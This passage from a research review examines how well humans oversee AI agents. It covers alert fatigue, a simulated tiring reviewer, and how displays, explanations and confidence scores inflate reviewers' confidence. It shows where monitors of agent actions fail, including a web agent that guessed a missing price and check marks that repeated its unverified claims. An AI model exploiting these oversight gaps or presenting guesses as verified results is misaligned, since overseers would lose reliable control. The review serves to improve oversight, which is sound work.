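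Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people have too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times.

| What varied | What happened to acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient | 10% lower |
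| More visits per year | No reliable change |
| More time since a new reminder was introduced | No general decline |

The 30% is a relative fall. If a clinician who averaged three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit, one who averaged four would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The number accepted hardly changes, as we would expect if a visit has time for only so many extra tasks. In that case, adding a reminder would mostly change which reminders clinicians act on, and nobody knows whether they would choose the most important ones.

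For the typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. Repeats made up 16.5% of reminders for clinicians at the lower quartile and 35.1% for those at the upper quartile. An increase of that size corresponds to acceptance about a third lower. But overriding a repeat can be sensible, because the clinician has already considered the question for that patient. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

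The evidence against desensitisation is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because only six new reminders ran long enough to analyse. Response to one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, peaked early and then fell, but patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation therefore seems to happen with some alerts and not others.

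All of these figures come from comparisons between clinicians, not from an experiment. Clinicians who receive more reminders tend to have sicker patients with more urgent problems to discuss. The analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses but couldn't measure interruptions or time pressure. After adjustment, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which simple overload doesn't easily explain. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as having patients who take many drugs, explains this result.

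Other research they review is similarly mixed. An influential earlier review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. In a randomised trial of public health messages, however, each additional message per week cut people's odds of remembering the content by 41%. When a hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists may not have become more attentive, since removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the rate even if nobody changes their behaviour.

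For coding agents, these results suggest cutting repeated prompts before worrying about the yearly total. But a command that looks the same may not be a repeat, because the second `python3 setup.py` of the day can run a different script from the first.

### Whether doctors are right to override

Override rates measure how often people dismiss alerts but not how often they are right to do so. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) checked 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul against the patients' medical records. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately. The alerts appeared on screen without interrupting the doctor, who didn't have to answer them.

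| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Couldn't be decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert** | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| **Irrelevant alert** | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| **Total** | 353 | 23 | 6 | 382 |

The doctors responded appropriately to 353 alerts, or 92.4%. A doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about 92.7% of them, because 354 were irrelevant. The catch rate is more informative. Doctors heeded only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, or 46%. They also acted inappropriately on 8 irrelevant ones.

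If we treat those 8 as false rejections and leave out the 6 undecided cases, the doctors' d′ was about 1.9, close to that of the reviewer in the threshold table. With 7.3% of alerts relevant, and if a miss and a needless change to an order are equally bad, the formula gives a best catch rate of only about 35%. The doctors' threshold would have been the best if a miss were somewhat less than twice as bad as a needless change. So the doctors could apparently tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well, but they still missed more than half of the relevant ones.

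These calculations are rough. With only 28 relevant alerts, the catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 64%. The sample also wasn't typical of the hospital's alerts. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, excluded drug interactions, and deliberately took similar numbers that the computer log classed as overridden (200) and not overridden (182). Many in the second group were actually overrides, because the doctor cancelled the order and placed it again within 48 hours. Counting those raised the override rate to 92.9%.

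The judges also disagreed often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47 on whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 on whether responses were appropriate. They settled disagreements by discussion, but another panel might have divided the 28 relevant alerts differently.

How often doctors override alerts, and how often those overrides are appropriate, varies widely with the hospital and the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The reviewers agreed with each other much more than those in Seoul did,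 with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97.

Some of that range must come from different standards. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for overriding an alert, and a panel can accept it or ask whether anyone did the monitoring. The same problem would arise if a company audited approvals of agent actions, because auditors could disagree about whether "I was watching the agent" is a good reason.

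A hospital where 95% of overrides are appropriate may still have a poor catch rate. In Seoul, 340 of 355 overrides (96%) were appropriate, mainly because so few alerts were relevant. An audit of overrides alone will tend to produce reassuring numbers wherever harm is rare.

### A simulation of a reviewer who tires

If people get worse at reviewing as prompts accumulate, asking them about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this possibility with a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. A guard that combines fixed rules with an AI model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a cutoff run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer.

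The reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

In this formula, ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review. It reaches 60% at the 45th review and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

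Lowering the guard's cutoff means fewer dangerous actions run automatically, but the reviewer tires sooner and approves more of the dangerous ones that arrive late. Turan varied the cutoff to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
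|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three simulated reviewers, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of actions. Turan states that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no people took part. If reviewers did not tire, escalating fewer actions would have no safety benefit in the simulation.

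Some of the simulation's other assumptions are also doubtful. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The reviewer never recovers, although people take breaks. A single author judged 83 of the 125 actions to be dangerous, so the simulation is weak evidence about queues in which harm is rare.

Ancker and colleagues found no effect of total workload over a year, but the model concerns the number of reviews in one sitting, so their results neither confirm it nor rule it out. To test the model, researchers would need to place dangerous actions at random points in a long session and measure how the catch rate changed. They could then replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one.

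The model also leaves out a second possible benefit of escalating less. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and a filter lets nine in ten of the acceptable ones run without a prompt. The base rate in the reviewer's queue rises to about 9%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighs both errors equally, the best catch rate rises from about 10% to 44%, even without fatigue. This assumes that the filter never lets a harmful action through and that the remaining acceptable actions are no harder to recognise, though real filters probably remove the easiest cases first. In Yan's experiment with an imaginary assistant, people who received mostly overreaching requests blocked no more of them than people who also saw all the routine requests.

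### What happens to confidence

The threshold model predicts how confident a calibrated reviewer should be, which is useful because few studies have examined this. The table uses the same reviewer as before, with a d′ of 2 and the best threshold for each queue.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false rejections | Catch rate | Approved actions that are acceptable | Rejected actions that are harmful |
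|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 99.1% | 67% |
| 1% | 50 | 75% | 99.7% | 8% |

As harm becomes rarer, a calibrated reviewer should become more confident in approvals, from 84% to over 99%, even if the catch rate falls sharply. The appropriate confidence in an approval differs by less than one percentage point between the reviewer who catches 10% of harmful actions and the one who catches 75%. A reviewer's average confidence in approvals is therefore almost useless for judging how many harmful actions they catch. The doctors in Seoul could have been 96% sure of each override and perfectly calibrated on average, while missing more than half of the relevant alerts.

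When missing a harmful action would do serious damage, a reviewer who is uncomfortable rejecting an action that is 92% likely to be fine will demand too much evidence before rejecting one.

The measurements come mainly from radiology. Evans and colleagues describe work by David Gur's group in which the frequency of disease did not change how well radiologists separated diseased from normal cases, but did change their confidence ratings, as a shifted threshold would. In *can prevalence expectations drive radiologists behavior*, one of three groups gave higher average confidence ratings to normal images when they expected more abnormal ones (P = 0.038). A finding in one group is weak evidence. Radiologists' ratings also often express how suspicious an image looks, so a higher rating for a normal image may mean more suspicion rather than more certainty of being right.

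Neither result shows whether people's confidence matched their accuracy better or worse when disease was rare. There is even less evidence about volume and repetition. Ancker and Park used records of what doctors did, which don't show how sure the doctors were. A doctor who overrides the same warning for the tenth time could be certain or have stopped thinking about it.

Confidence may be most misleading just after the base rate changes. In the skin lesion experiment, people who had seen little disease and received feedback stayed reluctant to report it in the next set of pictures. Suppose a reviewer has adjusted to a queue where 1% of actions are harmful and where wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad, and is rightly 99% sure of each approval. The agent then gets access to a less familiar system, and 10% of its flagged actions become harmful, though the prompts may look much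 as they did before. If the reviewer keeps the old threshold and their confidence lags as in the experiment, they will still feel 99% sure of each approval, but only about 91% of approved actions will be acceptable.

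## How explanations and displayed confidence change reviewers' judgement

Reviewers usually see an action alongside other material, such as a description, the agent's reasons, a log of its earlier steps, or a confidence score. Designers hope this material will help reviewers catch more mistakes, but in some recent experiments it made people more confident without clearly making them right more often.

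### Three summaries of a web agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington studied how people check a web agent, an AI agent that operates a browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). They used Magentic-UI, a system that lists every step the agent takes, with screenshots and short summaries.

In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

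Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. The citation design gave a written justification with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged three finished results with each summary. Two of the three results were wrong.

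| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is uncertain because each figure for wrong results is based on just 23 judgements, with the specification beating the flowchart by 15 correct judgements to 9. Each design also had its own tasks, and the mistakes in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. People using the specification went back to the agent's full log more often, so it may have helped partly because it contained too little about the process to satisfy them.

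### A new display and twelve reviewers

For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with the full log. Clicking a requirement took the user to the step or screenshot that supported it. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unclear, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web themselves, had about five minutes per result, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

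| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong result | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts of rejected results are calculated from the published averages. By these counts, people caught no more mistakes with the new display, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer needless rejections.

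With the old display, people who accepted a wrong result were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one, but with the new display they were 0.1 points more confident. Low confidence was therefore no longer a useful sign that an acceptance was a mistake.

The samples are tiny, with only 11 wrongly accepted results per display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that confidence in those results rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. The interval for the fall in confidence on rightly accepted results runs from −0.84 to 0.35, so that confidence may not have fallen. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people somewhat less accurate or much more accurate.

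A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of 0.1 to 2.9 points for the change in the confidence gap. This calculation treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave several. The experiment is a good reason to measure confidence separately for right and wrong approvals, but a poor basis for predicting how much a particular display will distort that confidence.

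### Why a sensible-looking process persuades people

In the study of the three summaries, people who accepted wrong results often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others pointed to the presence of supporting evidence.

A sensible plan is weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers usually come from sensible plans too. If 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones come from sensible plans, seeing a sensible plan raises a 50% chance that the answer is right to only about 51%. The aquarium plan was fine, but one step used a guessed price, and a summary of the plan would not show that mistake.

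The check marks may have had a similar effect. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green check mark. A participant who relied on the mark was relying on the agent's claim, repeated in a more official-looking form. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the marks contributed to the extra confidence, but they didn't test a version without them.

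Participants often redid the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots, then missed an error elsewhere. Several worried about sources the agent had never looked at. One remarked that they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete, which is hard to judge from a log of the agent's actions.

Developers appear to use similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their coding experiment said they didn't look at much of an agent's work "unless it is not working", which means they would notice a crash but not damage that causes no visible failure.

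### Evidence that people can operate

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to make checking less like reading a report. They first reviewed 96 recorded runs of web agents. The runs averaged about 12 steps, only about three of which mattered for verifying the answer.

The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the web pages an agent's answer is based on. It opens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters kept, and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user can correct the location on the page and see the right listings without starting again.

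Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and a simpler interface with source links. Both interfaces included the agent's step-by-step log. Participants had to submit the right answer, so rejecting a wrong one wasn't enough.

| | Simpler interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers submitted | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| When the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
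| When the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time for a right answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving was statistically significant, and people also reported less effort. People gave four more right answers out of 56, but this gain was not significant (p = 0.29). Confidence rose by more than a point, but the averages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether HANSEL made people more confident mainly when they were right, which would be an improvement, or more confident about everything. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of 28 cases.

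The recordings show that with the simpler interface, people often spent time repeating the agent's searches in their own browser. With HANSEL, they finished half of their correct checks without leaving the program. This saves time when the pages selected by the language model contain the mistake. But the model missed about one in seven of the pages human annotators considered relevant, and it could select only from pages the agent had visited.

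Zhang and colleagues also saw people use the evidence in different ways. Some treated it as a starting point for their own investigation, while others checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the result. HANSEL does make it easier to notice when an agent has answered from memory without consulting any page, because there is then no evidence to display, which should make a user suspicious.

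### When explanations make checking cheaper

The worry that explanations persuade people to accept bad advice predates web agents. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in connection with the "white-box paradox", in which an explanation makes wrong advice look reliable.

Newer results are mixed. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose during the task even though the explanation didn't improve their accuracy. But the effect on confidence was small, and the reported statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

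A larger experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), with about 200 people, found no effect of explanations on confidence. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 for people who saw no explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 for the groups who saw one of two kinds. Explanations evidently don't always inflate confidence. But confidence in this experiment was a poor guide to whether the AI's advice was right, since it was only about 0.1 points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

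Explanations can also help. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that they can reduce over-reliance, and Grunde-McLaughlin, who worked on that study too, cites it for the point that people put less effort into checking when checking is cumbersome. The reasoning is easiest to see as a comparison of costs. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

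Suppose 5% of an agent's results are wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, and a missed error wastes an hour. Each check then saves an average of 1.8 minutes, before subtracting the time it takes. It makes sense for a reviewer to skip a four-minute check but not a one-minute check. An explanation that shortens the check from four minutes to one could therefore help reviewers catch more errors, even if it doesn't make each check more accurate.

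HANSEL fits this argument better than its accuracy figures suggest, because its participants had to check every answer. Making checks easier could save them time but couldn't make them check more often. It might lead to more checks at work, where people can skip them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly note that many participants in their experiment did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

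The content of an explanation also matters. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which explanations improved people's judgement of their own ability when they showed how the model's reasoning differed from the person's. The fuller prompts that helped people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues let them compare an action with the user's instructions. A green check mark that repeats the agent's claim gives the reviewer no new information to check that claim against.

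### How recommendations move the threshold

A display can also change how much evidence people require before they say yes. Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment compared four kinds of AI help with no help, using an AI that was right 70% of the time. The table shows how far each kind moved the threshold (c) for accepting that a theme was present.

| Help | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
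| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for weighing the evidence, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The threshold shifted most when an explanation accompanied the recommendation. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different threshold, and Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as open to the shift as novices. That goes a little far, since similar thresholds overall don't prove that recommendations moved experts and novices equally.

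Accepting a theme is more like approving an action than rejecting one, though the parallel is loose. If an explanation moved a reviewer of agent actions the same distance, 0.34, towards approval, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold initially midway between the two curves would catch 75% of harmful actions instead of 84%, and would reject 9% of acceptable ones instead of 16%. In a queue with equal numbers of each, accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point, so a company that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that reviewers were missing more harmful actions.

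The group without a recommendation kept its threshold but took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. An approval prompt can't easily copy the display this group saw, because the proposed action is itself a recommendation.

Detailed explanations can also make language models reject more as reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that came with increasingly thorough descriptions of how another model had checked them. The reviewing models caught nearly every error throughout, which was easy because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always shown. But the false rejection rate of the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%, while the two most advanced models barely changed. People may react differently, but anyone testing an explanation format should count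 false rejections as well as missed errors.

### Confidence scores that separate right from wrong

A system can display a confidence level instead of an explanation. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half of the puzzles.

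In the study, a confidence label counted as "calibrated" if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and "miscalibrated" if it was the other way round. In this report's terms, that is closer to confidence discrimination, because a single high or low label can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with "calibrated" labels and by 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" ones. The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap could come from the puzzles themselves.

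The labels had a large effect on whether people changed their minds. The percentages below come from converting the published odds.

| First answer | AI's advice | Label | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Low confidence | 12% |
| Right | Wrong | High confidence | 32% |
| Wrong | Right | High confidence | 35% |
| Wrong | Right | Low confidence | 86% |

Misleading labels did the most damage when they led people to reject good advice. For reviewers of agent actions, the second row is more worrying, because it shows that people gave up a correct answer when the system expressed high confidence. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful (2.48 out of 4, against 1.87 for low-confidence), so user satisfaction ratings could favor a system that sounds certain.

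Fregosi and colleagues cite a contrary result from 2022, when Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that overstating an AI system's confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions, because people don't take stated probabilities at face value. Overstatement might make a useful signal harder to ignore by spreading the scores further apart, but it can't help if the scores are no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

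Li and Steyvers isolated this property in another paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, which is unrelated to the study of language models as reviewers. They asked 110 people which of four colours was most common in a moving field of dots. Each person worked with one of five simulated AI systems, saw its answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AUC in the table measures how well the system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

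| AI accuracy | AI's AUC for confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate system, which was right 55% of the time, helped people more than three systems that were right 66% of the time. This is because a person should follow a system only when its answer, given its stated confidence, is more likely to be right than their own. If the confidence of a 66% system is always the same, the person can't tell which answers to trust and does best by following it every time, for an accuracy of 66%. If the confidence of the 55% system perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the person can follow the right ones and rely on their own judgement for the rest. Someone who is right 57%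 of the time alone would then reach 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81%, assuming the two make unrelated mistakes. The participants reached 78%.

The same calculation gives about 84% for the more accurate system with an AUC of 0.99, so people left more of its potential unused. Li and Steyvers also point out that when a person can only guess, they have no good judgement to fall back on, so only the system's accuracy matters. A developer approving commands in an unfamiliar system may be close to guessing, though a low score could still prompt them to ask someone else.

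The gains would probably be smaller in approval work. Participants saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the system's scores meant, but developers rarely get such feedback. An AUC of 0.99 is also unusually good. Li and Steyvers found that AUC varied widely among real language models and was fairly high for some inaccurate ones.

### Confidence that drifts towards the machine's

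Displayed confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people the same income-prediction task as Ma and colleagues. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI system, and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time without its help.

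During the second round, people's average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. It was still closer in the third round than in the first, even though the AI was no longer present. Their accuracy didn't reliably change.

This drift towards the AI's confidence made most people's calibration worse. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% raised their confidence further above their accuracy. The drift improved calibration for the 25 people who were even more overconfident than the AI. Before people worked with the AI, the more confident ones were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17). Afterwards, the correlation was close to zero, so confidence was no longer a useful guide to whose judgement to trust.

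The experiment had no group that completed all three rounds without an AI system, so practice or ordinary drift could explain part of the change. Li and colleagues point out that confident people became less confident while hesitant people became more confident, which rules out a general boost from having help. But people with extreme averages in one round tend to be less extreme in the next anyway.

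Feedback weakened the effect. When people learned after each prediction whether they had been right, their confidence was not reliably closer to the AI's in the third round than in the first. Reviewers of agent actions seldom get such feedback, so their confidence may be more likely to shift toward the AI's.

It made no reliable difference whether participants received the AI's advice, pooled their decisions with it, or only watched it decide. Participants' confidence changed even when they only watched, which is close to supervising an agent.

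Extra confidence may affect decisions differently depending on the task. Among participants who received advice, those with worse calibration ignored more of the AI's right answers but accepted fewer of its wrong ones, probably because they were surer of their own predictions. A reviewer who has no answer of their own and finds the agent's action convincing could instead become surer about approving it.

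Asking reviewers how sure they are before showing them the AI's score may not be enough to keep the AI's scores from influencing their confidence. In the second round, participants rated their confidence in each prediction before they saw the AI's answer to that question, but their ratings still drifted, apparently because of the scores they had seen on earlier questions.

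## How time pressure affects decisions and confidence

People in Yan's experiment took only about eight seconds per action, and someone who clicks through prompts presumably takes less. A large number of prompts is one reason to hurry, but the time spent on each prompt separately affects both decisions and confidence.

### Evidence builds up until it reaches a bound

Psychologists often model quick decisions as evidence accumulation. In these models, a person keeps a running total of noisy evidence, which rises when the evidence favours one answer and falls when it favours the other. The person decides when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. Under a deadline, people move the bounds closer to the starting point, so they decide sooner, but noise is more likely to carry the total to the wrong bound.

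The mathematics is simplest if the total is the log-odds that one answer is right. If the two answers start out equally likely and the bounds are at +B and −B,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−B))

average time = B × (2 × accuracy − 1) / μ

where μ is the average rate at which evidence arrives. Suppose a reviewer's bound gives 90% accuracy and an average time of 10 seconds. Halving the bound cuts the time to about 3 seconds and accuracy to 75%.

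The reviewer who halves the bound can stay calibrated by reporting 75% confidence instead of 90%. If they still feel 90% sure, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points. A deadline harms calibration only if people don't realise how much evidence they have given up.

A flagged action is rarely equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. If 4% of flagged actions are unacceptable, a reviewer who knows that rate is 96% sure that an action is acceptable before reading it. The table shows what happens when that reviewer decides as soon as they reach a given level of certainty.

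| Certainty required | Right decisions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 76% |
| 98% | 98% | 51% |
| 97% | 97% | 26% |
| 96% | 96% | 0% |

A reviewer who decides at 97% confidence instead of 99% misses three times as many harmful actions. One who decides at 96% has no reason to read the prompt. The catch rates in the table were calculated with the same confidence required to reject as to approve, but letting the reviewer reject at 50% changes them by only about a point.

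### Confidence keeps forming after the choice

If confidence depended only on the total evidence at the moment of choice, it would be the same for every decision and couldn't separate right decisions from wrong ones. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* shows this in a simulation. Models therefore let evidence keep arriving after the choice. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* explains that this evidence can come from what the person saw in the last few tenths of a second before answering, which the brain may still be processing. This late evidence tends to support a right choice and contradict a wrong one.

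In the simple model above, the AUC for confidence after s more seconds of processing is

AUC = Φ(√(μ × s))

For the same reviewer, the AUC for how well confidence separates correct decisions from errors is 0.77 with three more seconds after the decision, 0.66 with one second, and 0.5 (chance) with none. The decision bound doesn't appear in the formula for this AUC, so the model predicts that hurrying the decision lowers accuracy but doesn't affect the AUC, while cutting the time afterwards reduces it.

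The second half of that prediction has some support. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* fitted a model to 15 patients' decisions and estimated that they judged their confidence about 0.3 seconds after making a choice, on average. In patients with longer delays, confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022) tested the effect of hurrying the choice. They asked 32 people to judge which way a field of dots was moving and to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. The instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others.

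| | Stress on accuracy | Stress on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision time | 0.83 seconds | 0.65 seconds |
| Right decisions | 78.8% | 76.2% |
| Average confidence | 4.65 | 4.55 |
| M-ratio | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Under time pressure, confidence fell slightly along with accuracy. Desender and colleagues argue that people's insight into their own accuracy didn't improve, even though the M-ratio rose, which would normally suggest that it had. A lower d′ raises the ratio automatically, and people notice a mistake more easily when they made it by answering too soon than when poor evidence caused it. When the researchers measured how strongly evidence kept accumulating after the choice, relative to before it, speed made no difference. A company that compared reviewers by M-ratio could therefore reward the hasty ones.

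These decisions took less than a second. Reading a shell command involves several steps, so the seconds in the worked example are only illustrative.

### Whether confidence falls as far as accuracy

The most direct test of time pressure on calibration comes from nursing. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2012), 34 experienced nurses and 63 students judged whether simulated patients were at risk of a critical event such as cardiac arrest. They judged 12 patients with a 20-second limit for each, then 13 with no limit, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

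The time limit had no reliable effect on accuracy or overall confidence, and the calibration curves barely changed. It raised confidence on easy cases and lowered it on difficult ones. Both shifts were in the right direction, since the nurses were underconfident on easy cases and overconfident on difficult ones. But 20 seconds may have been enough time to read five vital signs, and the timed cases always came first, so practice could have hidden some of the harm.

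Where time limits did reduce accuracy, they didn't always reduce confidence. In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, time pressure cut success rates from 73.8% to 67.9% but didn't significantly change confidence (p = 0.056), and participants were overconfident with and without it. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a 10-minute limit on a whole test of visual puzzles lowered accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations and confidence by 0.69. Even a 20-minute limit, which most people could meet comfortably, lowered both. People had clearly noticed that they were doing worse, but these figures can't show whether calibration held, because they are standard deviations of two different measures.

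Even less research has examined discrimination. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* found that more confident answers were more accurate, and that this relationship didn't change reliably with the deadline. Overall, the evidence suggests that people sometimes lower their confidence enough under time pressure and sometimes don't, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen with approval prompts.

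### Time limits with AI advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but worse one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per puzzle.

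The table gives results without timers, then with them. The score gives half a point for a workable medicine. Over-reliance is the share of poorer or wrong recommendations that people accepted.

| Advice | Time per puzzle | Score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 seconds | 66% → 51% | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 76 → 41 seconds | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 seconds | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

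When Swaroop and colleagues showed people the AI's advice along with the puzzle, time pressure made them accept far more of the AI's mistakes, but their score hardly fell. Following the AI saved time, and its advice was usually right. As with rare harm, overall accuracy can barely change while people miss more errors. The study didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether the people who accepted more mistakes also felt less sure.

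Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) recorded participants' confidence in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants said whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. Participants knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The second column is calculated from the published averages.

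| Viewing time | Right before the AI's answer | Right after it | Answers changed |
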